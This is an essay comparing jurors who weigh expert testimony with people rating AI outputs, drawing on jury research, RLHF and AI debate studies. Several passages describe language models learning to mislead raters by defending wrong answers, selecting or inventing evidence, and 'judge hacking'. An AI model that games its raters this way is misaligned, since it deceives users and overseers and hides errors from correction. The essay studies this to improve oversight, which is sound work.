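# Juries and expert witnesses as a precedent for people rating superhuman AI outputs

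## Why jurors are compared with people who rate AI outputs

Parties to a lawsuit call expert witnesses when the case depends on knowledge that jurors lack, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a federal judge, asked in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901 how jurors can choose between two experts when each draws on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". The expert is there because the jurors are, in Hand's phrase, "incompetent for such a task", yet the court leaves them to decide which expert to believe. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call it the fundamental paradox of expert evidence that the people with the power to evaluate the testimony know less about its subject than the witnesses do.

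Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same problem. They train their systems partly on the judgments of people who read a system's answers and say which are better, and on many subjects the system knows more than they do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that people may be unable to judge whether a superhuman system has behaved well, or even whether its justification for its behavior is sound. Jurors and raters are both lay judges, people who must decide a question without the expertise of those arguing it. Courts have relied on lay judges for much longer than AI developers have. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, dates what may be the first true expert witness before a jury to 1620, and psychologists have run experiments on jurors for decades.

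### How expert testimony reaches a jury

An ordinary witness may normally testify only to facts they observed. An expert may also give opinions, which are inferences from their own or someone else's observations. Few people see a given accident, but many can offer an opinion about its cause, so a lawyer who dislikes one expert's view can look for another. The parties choose, brief, prepare and pay their experts. Saks cites an experiment in which researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files and randomly assigned each to one side. Without any prompting, the experts' views tilted toward the side that had hired them.

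Before an expert testifies to the jury, the trial judge checks the expert's qualifications and whether the testimony is reliable. Lawyers call this step gatekeeping, and the legal test for it has changed several times. In direct examination, the lawyer who called the expert asks questions that let the expert give an opinion and the reasons for it. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer tries to expose weaknesses in the testimony, and that side may call its own expert. A federal trial judge can also appoint an expert, although the drafters of that rule expected the mere possibility of this to make the parties' experts more careful. At the end of the trial, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, and they deliberate in private until they reach a verdict.

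Jurors do not have to settle the science. The burden of proof determines which side loses if they remain in doubt. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts need this rule because they cannot wait for a scientific answer. Diamond and Lempert (2018), in their *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, describe the English case of Folkes v. Chadd, which concerned whether an embankment had caused the decay of Wells Harbor. By the third trial, in 1783, eminent engineers were testifying on both sides. More than two hundred years later, the question still has no definitive scientific answer.

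The lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup are a recent equivalent. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes trials in which opposing scientists disputed whether the product had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer. One trial judge observed that the jury had found that Roundup more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness, while credible evidence remained on both sides of the scientific debate.

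### How human approval trains an AI system

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a language model that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and train it further on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Second, people compare answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number for its quality. Third, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this step many times.

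The standard reward model uses a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% prefer it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. The scores reflect truth only insofar as raters prefer true answers. Developers today also use signals other than human approval. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they can reward correct answers directly. The comparison with jurors therefore matters most for questions without such a check.

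When raters, like jurors, cannot check what they are told, a system can gain more approval by becoming more convincing than by becoming more accurate. Suppose raters approve a correct answer with probability p and a wrong one with probability q. A system that is correct a fraction c of the time then receives an average approval of q + c(p − q). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% increases approval by 4 points. Keeping accuracy at 50% but making wrong answers slightly more convincing, so that q rises to 0.5, increases it by 5. Once q equals p, greater accuracy no longer increases approval, and approval carries no information about whether an answer is right.

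Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces this drift. They trained a small language model to score well with a reward model, which automatically imitates human ratings. Before and after training, they measured how often the language model's answers were correct and how often people under time pressure rated them correct. In one test, people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and they earned more for correct decisions. After training with a reward model built from a large public collection of human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by selecting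 favorable evidence or inventing it.

Three minutes is very little time to read several thousand words, and more careful raters might have been fooled less often. But the experiment shows that raters can be deceived without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues explain the result by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once people make it a target.

### Consultancy and debate

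In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, one of two experimental setups for studying lay judges who face a better-informed AI. A single expert argues for one of two answers, and the lay judge may question the expert before choosing. Half of the time, they assign the expert the wrong answer. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones teach a model only to sound truthful. A real system may be right much more than half the time, so the error rate in consultancy is not an estimate of the error rate among ordinary raters.

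The closest courtroom parallel to rating AI outputs is a trial where only one side calls an expert and jurors may submit questions to the witness, as in Arizona. Saks considers one-sided expert testimony worse than it looks, because the lack of disagreement makes the matter appear settled.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a lay judge picks the winner. It distinguishes tasks that people can do themselves, tasks that they cannot do but can judge, and harder tasks in which they cannot judge an answer even when it is explained, because its flaw is too subtle for them to find. Hand placed jurors in this last position. Debate is meant to help by rewarding a second AI for finding the flaw.

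Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each of these statements and be wrong, so the debate continues until neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every argument about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting.

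Debate resembles a trial with an opposing expert, except that each debater acts as both witness and lawyer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) draws on this likeness. It opens with a maxim of trial lawyers, that a case "is won or lost in jury selection", and tests panels of judges as well as single judges. In its experiments, people became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies. The paper also discusses judge hacking, in which an AI wins high scores by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right.

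### Substance, surface cues and two kinds of doubt

Most research on jurors starts from a dual-process account of persuasion, which holds that people handle a message in one of two ways. They may work through its substance, which for expert testimony means the data, method and reasoning, or they may rely on surface cues such as the speaker's credentials, confidence, pay, likeability and fluency. Psychologists call the careful route central or systematic processing and the quick one peripheral or heuristic processing; Hans uses the more familiar labels System 2 and System 1. People tend to take the careful route when they have both the motivation and the ability. According to Hans, a trial encourages careful thought through its long opposing presentations, its instructions and its deliberation, but jurors may fall back on surface cues when testimony becomes too confusing to follow. Hand's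 question is hard because motivation cannot make up for missing knowledge.

People who rate AI outputs take similar shortcuts. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Surface cues can be useful, since a qualified chemist is a better guide to chemistry than an unqualified one, but they lose their value when someone selects for them. If both parties can afford a witness with an impressive résumé, the résumés no longer help a juror choose between them. Similarly, a model that has learned to sound assured will sound assured even when it is wrong.

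A safeguard may change a lay judge's trust in two ways, and interpreting much of the evidence about juries depends on telling them apart. Sensitivity means trusting sound testimony more and unsound testimony less. Blanket skepticism means trusting all testimony less. For example, an experiment might use mock jurors, who are research participants deciding a simulated case. Some hear an expert whose study is sound and others hear one whose study is badly flawed, and half of each group also hears an opposing expert. The invented figures below show the percentage who accept the first expert's conclusion.

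| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70 | 60 |
| Opposing expert | 50 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only the flawed study would see acceptance fall from 60 to 40 and might report that the opposing expert had worked. But acceptance of the sound study falls by the same amount. Jurors favored good science over bad by 10 points both before and after the opposing expert spoke, so this is blanket skepticism. If the bottom row had been 72 and 35, the gap would have grown to 37 points, and the opposing expert would have made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science. Hans reports blanket skepticism in a mock-jury experiment, where an opposing expert increased doubt even about high-quality testimony.

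Blanket skepticism still matters in court, because a plaintiff who needs an expert to meet the burden of proof will lose more often, whether the science is good or bad. In AI training, a uniform drop in trust would change almost nothing. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, and those stay the same when raters mark every answer down by the same amount. Training on approval improves accuracy only to the extent that people trust right answers more than wrong ones, a gap written as p − q in the earlier calculation.

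### Four answers to Hand's question

Lawyers, judges and psychologists have given four main answers to the question of how jurors judge expert testimony. In one view, jurors who cannot check the substance believe whoever seems more like an expert, so credentials and confidence should sway them and the quality of a study should not. In another, jurors decide based on the evidence. Hans leans toward this view, and concludes from studies of real verdicts that errors caused by misunderstanding appear to be infrequent, even in complex cases.

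Hand thought that specialists should decide. He argued in the 1901 article that no tribunal could be competent unless its members had the specialized experience themselves, and in 1911 he was still asking for "unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance". *Expertise on Trial* (2018), a law review article, uses that passage as its epigraph. If Hand was right, presenting expert testimony better to jurors will not solve the problem.

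The last answer is that lay judgment works when experts face opposition and the court follows good procedure. Its supporters can accept that a juror who hears only one expert cannot judge the testimony, but they expect the same juror to do much better when an opponent has an incentive to point out flaws and the court allows time, clear instructions and discussion with other jurors. Debate between AIs relies on this answer, because the central claim of Irving and colleagues is useful only if a lay judge can recognize a good refutation when they hear one.

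## The view that jurors follow the messenger when they cannot follow the message

By the early 1990s, psychologists had separately tested how motivation and ability affect whether people judge a message by its substance. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played people a message in favor of comprehensive exams for college seniors, supposedly written either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or by a local high-school class. Listeners with no stake in the proposal judged it by its source, while those with a stake judged it by the quality of its arguments. In 1991 Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people also relied on the source's apparent expertise when a message was too complex to follow.

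Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, applied this to trials. They assumed that jurors want to weigh the arguments, and predicted that when testimony was hard to follow, jurors would rely on the expert's credentials instead.

### Credentials and difficult testimony

Cooper and colleagues adapted the records of several real cases into a one-hour video of a fictitious lawsuit. A worker claimed that PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted that he had been exposed to them, so the only dispute was whether they had caused his illness. Each side called one scientist to testify on that question.

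The plaintiff's expert, a professor of biochemistry, appeared in four versions that varied his language and his credentials. In the complex versions he spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy", and in the plain ones he spoke of liver damage and diseases of the immune system. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the complex and plain testimony contained equivalent information. In the versions with impressive credentials, he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 peer-reviewed articles and the editorship of a journal. In the others he had degrees from obscure institutions, a job at a large state university and far fewer articles. The defense expert always had impressive credentials and used complex language.

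The 54 mock jurors came from the Princeton area, 14 of them from a retirement community. Each saw one version, gave a verdict without deliberating, and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Found for the plaintiff | Mean estimate that PCBs were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, impressive credentials | 12 | 91% | 96 |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49 |
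| Plain testimony, impressive credentials | 14 | 64% | 53 |
| Plain testimony, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70 |

When the testimony was complex, better credentials raised the estimate by 47 points. When it was plain, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply that the interaction between credentials and complexity accounts for about 20% of the variation in ratings that remains after setting the other factors aside (a partial eta squared of about 0.20), which psychologists would call a large effect.

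The verdicts are weaker evidence. The group sizes imply that 11 of 12 jurors sided with the eminent expert who used jargon and 10 of 16 with the one with modest credentials. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, using a test designed for small samples. The same test on those counts gives about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. The case for the credentials effect therefore depends mostly on the probability estimates and on jurors' confidence in their verdicts, which followed the same pattern.

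Some of the results do not fit the theory well. In the top row of the table, jurors rated the two opposing experts as about equally qualified, and both were hard to follow. Credentials alone gave jurors little reason to prefer either side, yet nearly all sided with the plaintiff. In the second row, the defense expert had the better credentials, and a majority still sided with the plaintiff. Credentials shifted opinions, but something else in the case favored the plaintiff. It is also unclear whether complexity stopped jurors from following the testimony. They answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, and scores did not differ between versions.

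More worryingly, the same eminent professor was much more convincing in jargon than in plain English (top and third rows). Cooper and colleagues suggest that impressive language and an impressive résumé may reinforce each other. They also speculate that jurors expected an eminent scientist to sound technical and reacted badly when he did not. If the result holds up, an eminent expert would have a reason not to explain things clearly, and so would an AI system whose raters already regard it as an authority.

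### Pay, confidence and likeability

Credentials can also count against an expert. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments with mock jurors in a civil case. One varied the expert's fee and credentials. According to Vierling's *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom*, jurors accepted the plaintiff's position in every condition except the one where a highly credentialed expert received a very large fee, and they found that expert annoying and unbelievable. Another experiment kept the credentials high and varied the fee and how often the expert testified. Jurors rejected the expert who was highly paid and testified often. In the last experiment, jurors held high pay and frequent testimony against the expert when the testimony was complex, but seem to have ignored both when it was easy to understand. This supports the 1996 finding that jurors rely more on surface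 cues as the substance gets harder.

More confidence does not always make a witness more credible. Psychologists at the University of Alabama showed 299 undergraduates one of three videos of a prosecution expert testifying that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In the low-confidence version, he hesitated and his voice shook. In the medium version, he spoke steadily and called himself "reasonably certain". In the high version, he spoke fast and loudly and called himself "certain". Students rated the medium witness as the most credible.

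The level of confidence accounted for about half of the variation in credibility ratings, mostly because students rated the visibly nervous witness as less credible. Ratings for the medium and high versions differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. Students did not rate the "certain" witness as significantly more confident than the "reasonably certain" one, but they did rate him as less trustworthy and less likeable. He may have lost credibility by overclaiming, although his pace and volume changed too.

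*Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) reports two experiments with 456 people in total. Participants chose between death and life in prison for a convicted murderer after a psychologist had testified that he was dangerous. The psychologist was either likeable (modest and friendly) or dislikeable (arrogant and condescending). The quality of the evidence also varied. The better expert was a specialist with 14 years of experience who had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours, and the worse one was a general psychotherapist who had spent 30 minutes with him.

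In the first experiment, partial eta squared was 0.19 for the quality of the evidence and 0.07 for likeability. The second experiment added a neutral version, and the values were 0.13 for quality and 0.07 for likeability. Likeable experts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, but being dislikeable lowered persuasiveness by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The neutral version was a written transcript and the others were partly on video, so the difference in format may have affected that comparison. A dislikeable expert with good evidence scored 69, about the same as a likeable expert with poor evidence, who scored 67. Neither likeability nor quality had a significant effect on the sentence.

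Sounding knowledgeable may do little to make an expert more persuasive. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) reports a study in which 136 students saw a similar sentencing case with an expert who displayed either more or less knowledge. Students liked the less knowledgeable expert better, but the level of knowledge displayed had little practical effect on whether they agreed with the expert or on the sentence they favored. However, students rated both experts as fairly knowledgeable, so the contrast was mild.

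### Whether a layperson's choice must be arbitrary

The legal scholar Scott Brewer made a philosophical case for this view in 1998. He argued that courts owe the parties a decision reached by reasoning that is not arbitrary, which he called intellectual due process. A layperson who must choose between two scientists lacks the knowledge to judge the science. Checking each argument for coherence doesn't help much, because two competent scientists will usually both pass. Credentials are often evenly matched, and it takes some expertise to know which ones matter. Demeanor is least reliable where a convincing manner is well paid, as it is in court. A juror who picks the right expert on such grounds has been lucky, and the losing side has no good reason to accept the result.

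Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic. He accepts that many of an expert's statements are *esoteric*, meaning a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice may still have good reasons to think one of two experts has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments by qualified people, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

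A novice who cannot follow an argument can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves the first expert's points unanswered, the novice may reasonably take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them.

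Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most mathematical part of the paper. Let H be the disputed claim. Learning that expert X believes H should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds should be multiplied again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

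Suppose an expert, X, would believe a claim H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. A novice who thinks H is 50% likely should move to 80% on learning that X believes it. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the novice should move to about 94%. But if Y is a devoted follower who believes whatever X believes, Y would agree with X whether or not H is true, so the novice should stay at 80%, even if there were a thousand such followers. Goldman shows that Y adds nothing whenever Y is just as likely to go along with X's mistakes as with X's correct beliefs, even if Y doesn't always follow X.

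As an example of how financial interests may bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge at first later become easy for anyone to check. Few people could say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice can learn to trust a person who keeps getting such predictions right. Jurors rarely have this kind of evidence, since a dispute about what caused one person's cancer may never be settled clearly enough to show which expert was right.

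### When surface cues are good evidence

If Goldman is right, jurors who rely on surface cues do not necessarily judge badly. How well they judge depends on whether the cues track accuracy and whether the experts differ on them for reasons other than one side's skill in choosing witnesses.

Jurors often rely on credentials when they cannot follow the testimony. In the PCB experiment, jurors who could not follow a little-published scientist, and heard a more eminent one disagree with him, put the chance that he was right at 49%. That seems sensible. When they could follow him, his modest credentials did not hurt him. The experiment could not show whether jurors would have accepted bad science from an eminent professor, because the evidence was the same in all four versions. Testing that requires experiments in which the expert's evidence is deliberately flawed.

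Jurors also have good reason to suspect hired experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 108 experts reviewed the same files, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations on some comparisons. The researchers varied the side that experts thought had hired them, but not the fee. A juror who distrusts only the most expensive expert may therefore miss equal bias in a modestly paid one.

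Jurors do respond to better information. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* reports an online experiment in which 275 mock jurors watched a staged malpractice trial where two medical experts disagreed. In some versions, one of them was a blind expert, who had formed an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. Without a blind expert, 46% of jurors found negligence. A blind expert for the plaintiff doubled the odds of that finding, which would raise the share to about 63%, and one for the defense halved them, which would lower it to about 30%.

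Likeability is the cue that least deserves to count as evidence, but it still moved ratings by more than ten points in the experiments. Part of the effect in earlier research may have been reasonable, though. Younan and Martire point out that the likeable experts in that research also admitted that they could be wrong, which is a mark of good testimony.

Most of what Younan and Martire varied as "quality" was on Goldman's list. Participants learned about the expert's training, past accuracy and record of working for each side, and whether independent specialists agreed. Their strong response to quality suggests that people can use good cues when they get them. It is weaker evidence on whether they can evaluate a method for themselves.

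The jurors in a small study of real homicide trials in Maine also relied on cues of mixed value. McCarthy Wilcox and NicDaeid (2018), in *Jurors' perceptions of forensic science expert witnesses*, surveyed 29 people after they had served and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 25 who ranked six qualifications, 80% put years of experience in the top three and 76% put university education there, while 80% put working in an accredited laboratory in the bottom three. Accreditation means that an outside body has examined the laboratory's work, so these jurors arguably neglected one of the more useful facts about a forensic scientist. They also mentioned confidence and demeanor as reasons to believe a witness.

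Surface cues therefore do influence lay judges, as the view holds, and difficult testimony probably increases that influence. The harm comes mainly from cues that carry no information, or that lawyers have already selected for when choosing experts.

### Two copies of one AI system

The problem is worse when both speakers are copies of one AI system, as they can be in a debate, or when a rater compares two answers written by one model. The copies have the same developer, training and test results, so a lay judge cannot use credentials or track records to choose between them, though a good record still helps the judge decide how far to trust the system in general. The judge cannot choose by comparing the debaters' interests either, because training rewards each debater for winning and so gives each the same reason to mislead.

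Asking more copies of the same model adds less than it seems to. Suppose a second copy would agree with the first 90% of the time if the first were right and 60% if it were wrong. A novice who was 80% confident in the first copy's answer should then become only about 86% confident. If the second copy were equally likely to agree either way, the novice should stay at 80%. A different company's model would be a better check if it made different mistakes. But Goldman notes that experts in the same field often share an influence even when they haven't influenced each other, and models trained on much of the same text may have this problem too.

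When the two speakers are copies of the same model, a judge can compare only their arguments. A human expert who wins an exchange may know more or may just perform better. Two copies have the same knowledge and skill, so if one side keeps winning when they argue a question repeatedly, its answer is probably easier to defend. That may be because the answer is true, or because it sounds more plausible to someone who does not know the subject. Irving and colleagues' central claim amounts to a bet that the true answer usually has the advantage. A judge who can check some of the statements directly, for instance by looking up a quotation, has a better chance of telling a true answer from one that only sounds plausible.

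## The view that jurors follow the evidence

Scholars who defend jurors rely mainly on real trials. The mock jurors in the PCB experiment watched a one-hour video and voted alone, while real jurors hear a whole trial and then discuss it. Vidmar, Lempert and colleagues (2000) defended jurors in *Amicus Brief*, submitted to the US Supreme Court in Kumho Tire v. Carmichael, a case about expert testimony. The 18 signatories, including Shari Seidman Diamond and Valerie Hans, disputed the claim that jurors stop deciding the facts for themselves once an expert testifies. The American Bar Foundation (2007) reports a talk in which Diamond said that, after years of studying juries, she found "an active problem solver" the most accurate description.

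According to Hans, jurors build a running story of what happened and try to fit each new piece of evidence into it. They readily accept evidence that fits and may disregard evidence that does not. Scientific and statistical testimony is hard to turn into a story, so jurors may make too little use of it rather than be dazzled by it.

### What jurors ask experts

In 1995 Arizona began allowing civil jurors to discuss the evidence during a trial instead of waiting until the end. To help evaluate the change, the state's supreme court let researchers film juries in Tucson from 1998. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) used the recordings of 50 civil trials, including the deliberations. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part. Lawyers and litigants were less willing, and the researchers obtained only 22% of the eligible trials.

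Arizona also lets jurors question witnesses. A juror writes down a question, and the judge discusses it with the lawyers out of the jury's hearing, then puts it to the witness if the law allows. Jurors submitted 829 questions in the 50 trials, 257 of them for the 122 experts who testified in person. Diamond and colleagues reasoned that jurors who relied on surface cues would ask experts nothing or ask only about their credentials.

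Only 15 of the 257 questions (5.8%) concerned credentials or experience. According to Hans, about a third concerned causation. In a malpractice case, a juror asked what else could have caused the damage and why the expert thought those causes less plausible. In a car-accident case, a juror asked how an engineer could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing the man's weight or how he was sitting.

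Jurors also tried to check testimony against something the witness did not control. Diamond and colleagues call this cross-checking, and it made up 42% of jurors' questions to all witnesses. Jurors asked whether an X-ray showed the injury that a doctor said she could feel, what the safety codes required, and whether a plaintiff wore his brace at home as well as at work. They trusted scans more than tests that rely on what a patient reports. Cross-checking makes sense for people who cannot judge a claim directly, and people rating AI answers do it when they look up a cited source.

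The low share of questions about credentials is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Experts usually begin by describing their training and experience, as Diamond and colleagues point out, so a juror who cared only about credentials would have had little left to ask. Jurors also asked no questions of just over half of the experts. This may mean that the testimony was clear or unimportant, but the researchers had also said they would expect jurors who simply deferred to ask nothing. Diamond and colleagues concede that jurors' questions about substance do not prove that they based their verdicts on it.

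Asking a good question doesn't guarantee that jurors will judge the answer well. In one malpractice trial, a man blamed his partial paralysis on nerve damage from the defendant's treatment, while the defense expert blamed an infection or other ailments. A juror asked how long paralysis takes to appear after nerve damage, and the defense expert replied that it would appear immediately. The jurors came back to this answer three times, decided that the defendant's treatment would have caused symptoms at once, and found for the defense.

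The juror had found a fact that could distinguish between the two explanations. But the answer came from a witness for one side, and the recordings cannot show whether it was correct. A rater who asks an AI to defend its own answer also gets the reply from a source that is not neutral, without knowing whether it is correct.

Interviews are a better way to find out, without asking about credentials, whether jurors relied on them. Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials. They found that jurors considered both the expert and the content of the testimony, contrary to the frequent criticism that jurors rely mainly on an expert's personal qualities. However, people do not always know what persuaded them, and jurors have a reason to describe themselves as conscientious. The result is also compatible with the dual-process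 account, because it doesn't show how much weight jurors give to each when the testimony is difficult.

### How jurors pool what they know

The recordings provide better evidence of how jurors influence one another, which experiments on single jurors cannot show. Diamond reported in 2007, in an article that Hans quotes, that jurors differed in how well they understood expert testimony, and that those who seemed to understand it best helped the others and tended to be the most influential. A jury's ability to follow an expert may therefore depend more on its most competent member than on its average one.

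Jury selection could make a large difference to whether anyone on a jury can follow a particular expert. If one person in ten can, a jury of twelve people chosen at random would include at least one such person about 72% of the time. But according to *Twelve Heads Better Than One*, courts often excuse better-educated people from service, and lawyers may challenge those who know something relevant to the case. If this halved the share of people who can follow the expert to one in twenty, the figure would fall to about 46%.

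The other jurors must also recognize the competent member, which is Hand's problem on a smaller scale. Judging a fellow juror is easier in some ways than judging a hired expert, because they can question the juror freely and nobody is paying the juror to take a side. But *The Problem of the Expert Juror* warns that a juror's mistaken expertise never faces cross-examination or rebuttal and usually stays hidden from the court. Diamond's observation also depends on the researchers' impression of who had mastered the evidence, and a fluent juror can easily give that impression without having mastered it.

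When researchers know the right answers, they can test jurors' understanding instead of relying on impressions. Hans and several coauthors tested mock jurors on DNA evidence before and after they deliberated. Jurors with less formal education started with a poorer understanding and gained the most from the discussion. Diamond and two coauthors checked jurors' understanding of the law in real deliberations and found that civil juries struggle with the judge's legal instructions but come to understand most of them reasonably well. People who rate AI answers on their own cannot learn from each other this way.

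### Whether the verdicts were sound

Most of the Arizona trials were not scientifically difficult. Of the 50 trials, 26 concerned motor vehicle accidents, and both sides called experts in only 24. The researchers also left out trials expected to last more than 12 days. Lempert looked at harder cases in a 1993 review, which Hans summarizes. He identified 13 trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had already examined closely. They included disputes over trade secrets, polluted groundwater, asbestos, junk bonds and antitrust law. Lempert rated the defensibility of 11 verdicts as high or moderate and two as low.

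He largely blamed lawyers and judges for the problems in the weaker verdicts. In the asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had the lung disease asbestosis to different degrees. Their expert testified that the disease was progressive, and the defense called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages to all the plaintiffs on the assumption that each would become as ill as the worst affected. In the groundwater trial, the jurors did not understand a question on the verdict form and asked the judge, whose explanation confused them further. They gave inconsistent answers, and the court overturned the verdict.

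The groundwater example supports Lempert's explanation, because clearer wording would probably have prevented the error. The asbestos example is more troubling. The defense made a mistake, but the jury also accepted an incomplete account from an expert whom nobody contradicted, and did not notice the gap itself. A rater who hears only one AI is likely to make the same kind of error.

"Defensible" is also a generous standard, and these were one scholar's ratings of a small, non-random sample. In Lempert's summary, most verdicts were close to what judges would have decided or seemed fair and reasonable. When the evidence is closely balanced, either verdict may meet that standard. If either verdict were defensible in 60% of complex trials and only one in the rest, juries that tossed a coin would reach defensible verdicts 80% of the time, and would reach 11 or more in 13 trials about half the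 time. The 60% is invented, but Lempert's total is consistent with a figure like it, so the accounts of how individual juries reasoned are more useful than the total.

In statistical studies, which cover many more trials, researchers ask trial judges and jurors how strong the evidence was, then compare the ratings with the verdicts. Hans reports that strength of evidence is consistently the best predictor of verdicts. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) found that it had the closest relationship with the verdict whether judges or jurors rated it. Another study found that it was also the most important influence on jurors' first votes, before other jurors could change their minds.

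This is good evidence that juries do not decide at random or mainly from prejudice, but much weaker evidence that they can tell sound science from unsound. A juror who has voted to convict has a reason to remember the evidence as strong. The judge's rating avoids that circularity, but the judge heard the same witnesses and usually has no scientific training either. If an expert convinced everyone in the courtroom that a flawed study was sound, the judge and jurors would rate the evidence as strong, the jury would decide accordingly, and the case would count as one in which the jury followed the evidence. An independent test requires someone outside the trial who already knows how good the evidence is.

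The relationship between evidence and verdicts also seems to weaken when the evidence is close. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) discusses an idea from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study *The American Jury*, that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence* (2023) describes supporting research in which several factors other than the evidence correlated strongly with outcomes when the prosecution's case was of moderate strength.

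In the same research, juries convicted more often when the prosecution presented more kinds of evidence, whether or not that evidence seemed strong. Variety can be a good reason to believe someone is guilty, since several independent signs of guilt are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But jurors who respond to variety regardless of strength may just be counting the kinds of evidence. Lawyers can add more kinds of evidence, and an AI system can similarly add more reasons for its answer.

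### How much a lay judge needs to understand

Lempert's most important reply to doubts about jurors is that a fair verdict seldom requires a scientist's understanding. In the trade secrets case, the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors, yet he found their preferred verdicts "eminently sensible" with one exception, because they did not need to master the chemistry to reach a fair outcome. Hans makes the general point that jurors need to understand only enough of the testimony to apply it to the facts of the case.

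The Arizona questions show why this is often enough. In the injury cases where the parties contested everything, 50.4% of the jurors' questions concerned whether people had behaved carefully or reasonably, which jurors can judge from ordinary experience. Diamond and colleagues also note that expert testimony sometimes did not matter. For example, a jury that had decided the defendant was not negligent did not need to know how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

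AI developers ask people to make some similar judgments. A rater does not have to be a chemist to see that an answer ignored the question, contradicted itself, misquoted a document or recommended something the user had ruled out. A person supervising an AI agent can tell that it sent an email after being told not to, without following its technical work. Raters can provide a useful signal on these points even if they cannot understand much of the output.

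Lempert's argument doesn't help when the rater has to decide the technical question itself, such as whether a proof is valid, a diagnosis is correct, or an argument that an AI system is safe has a hidden flaw. The rater has no separate question of fairness to answer instead. In terms of the earlier calculation, the gap between p and q is wide for mistakes raters can see but may be close to zero for mistakes they can't. Training on raters' approval will then remove the visible mistakes and leave the others, so the system's answers will look more reliable than they are.

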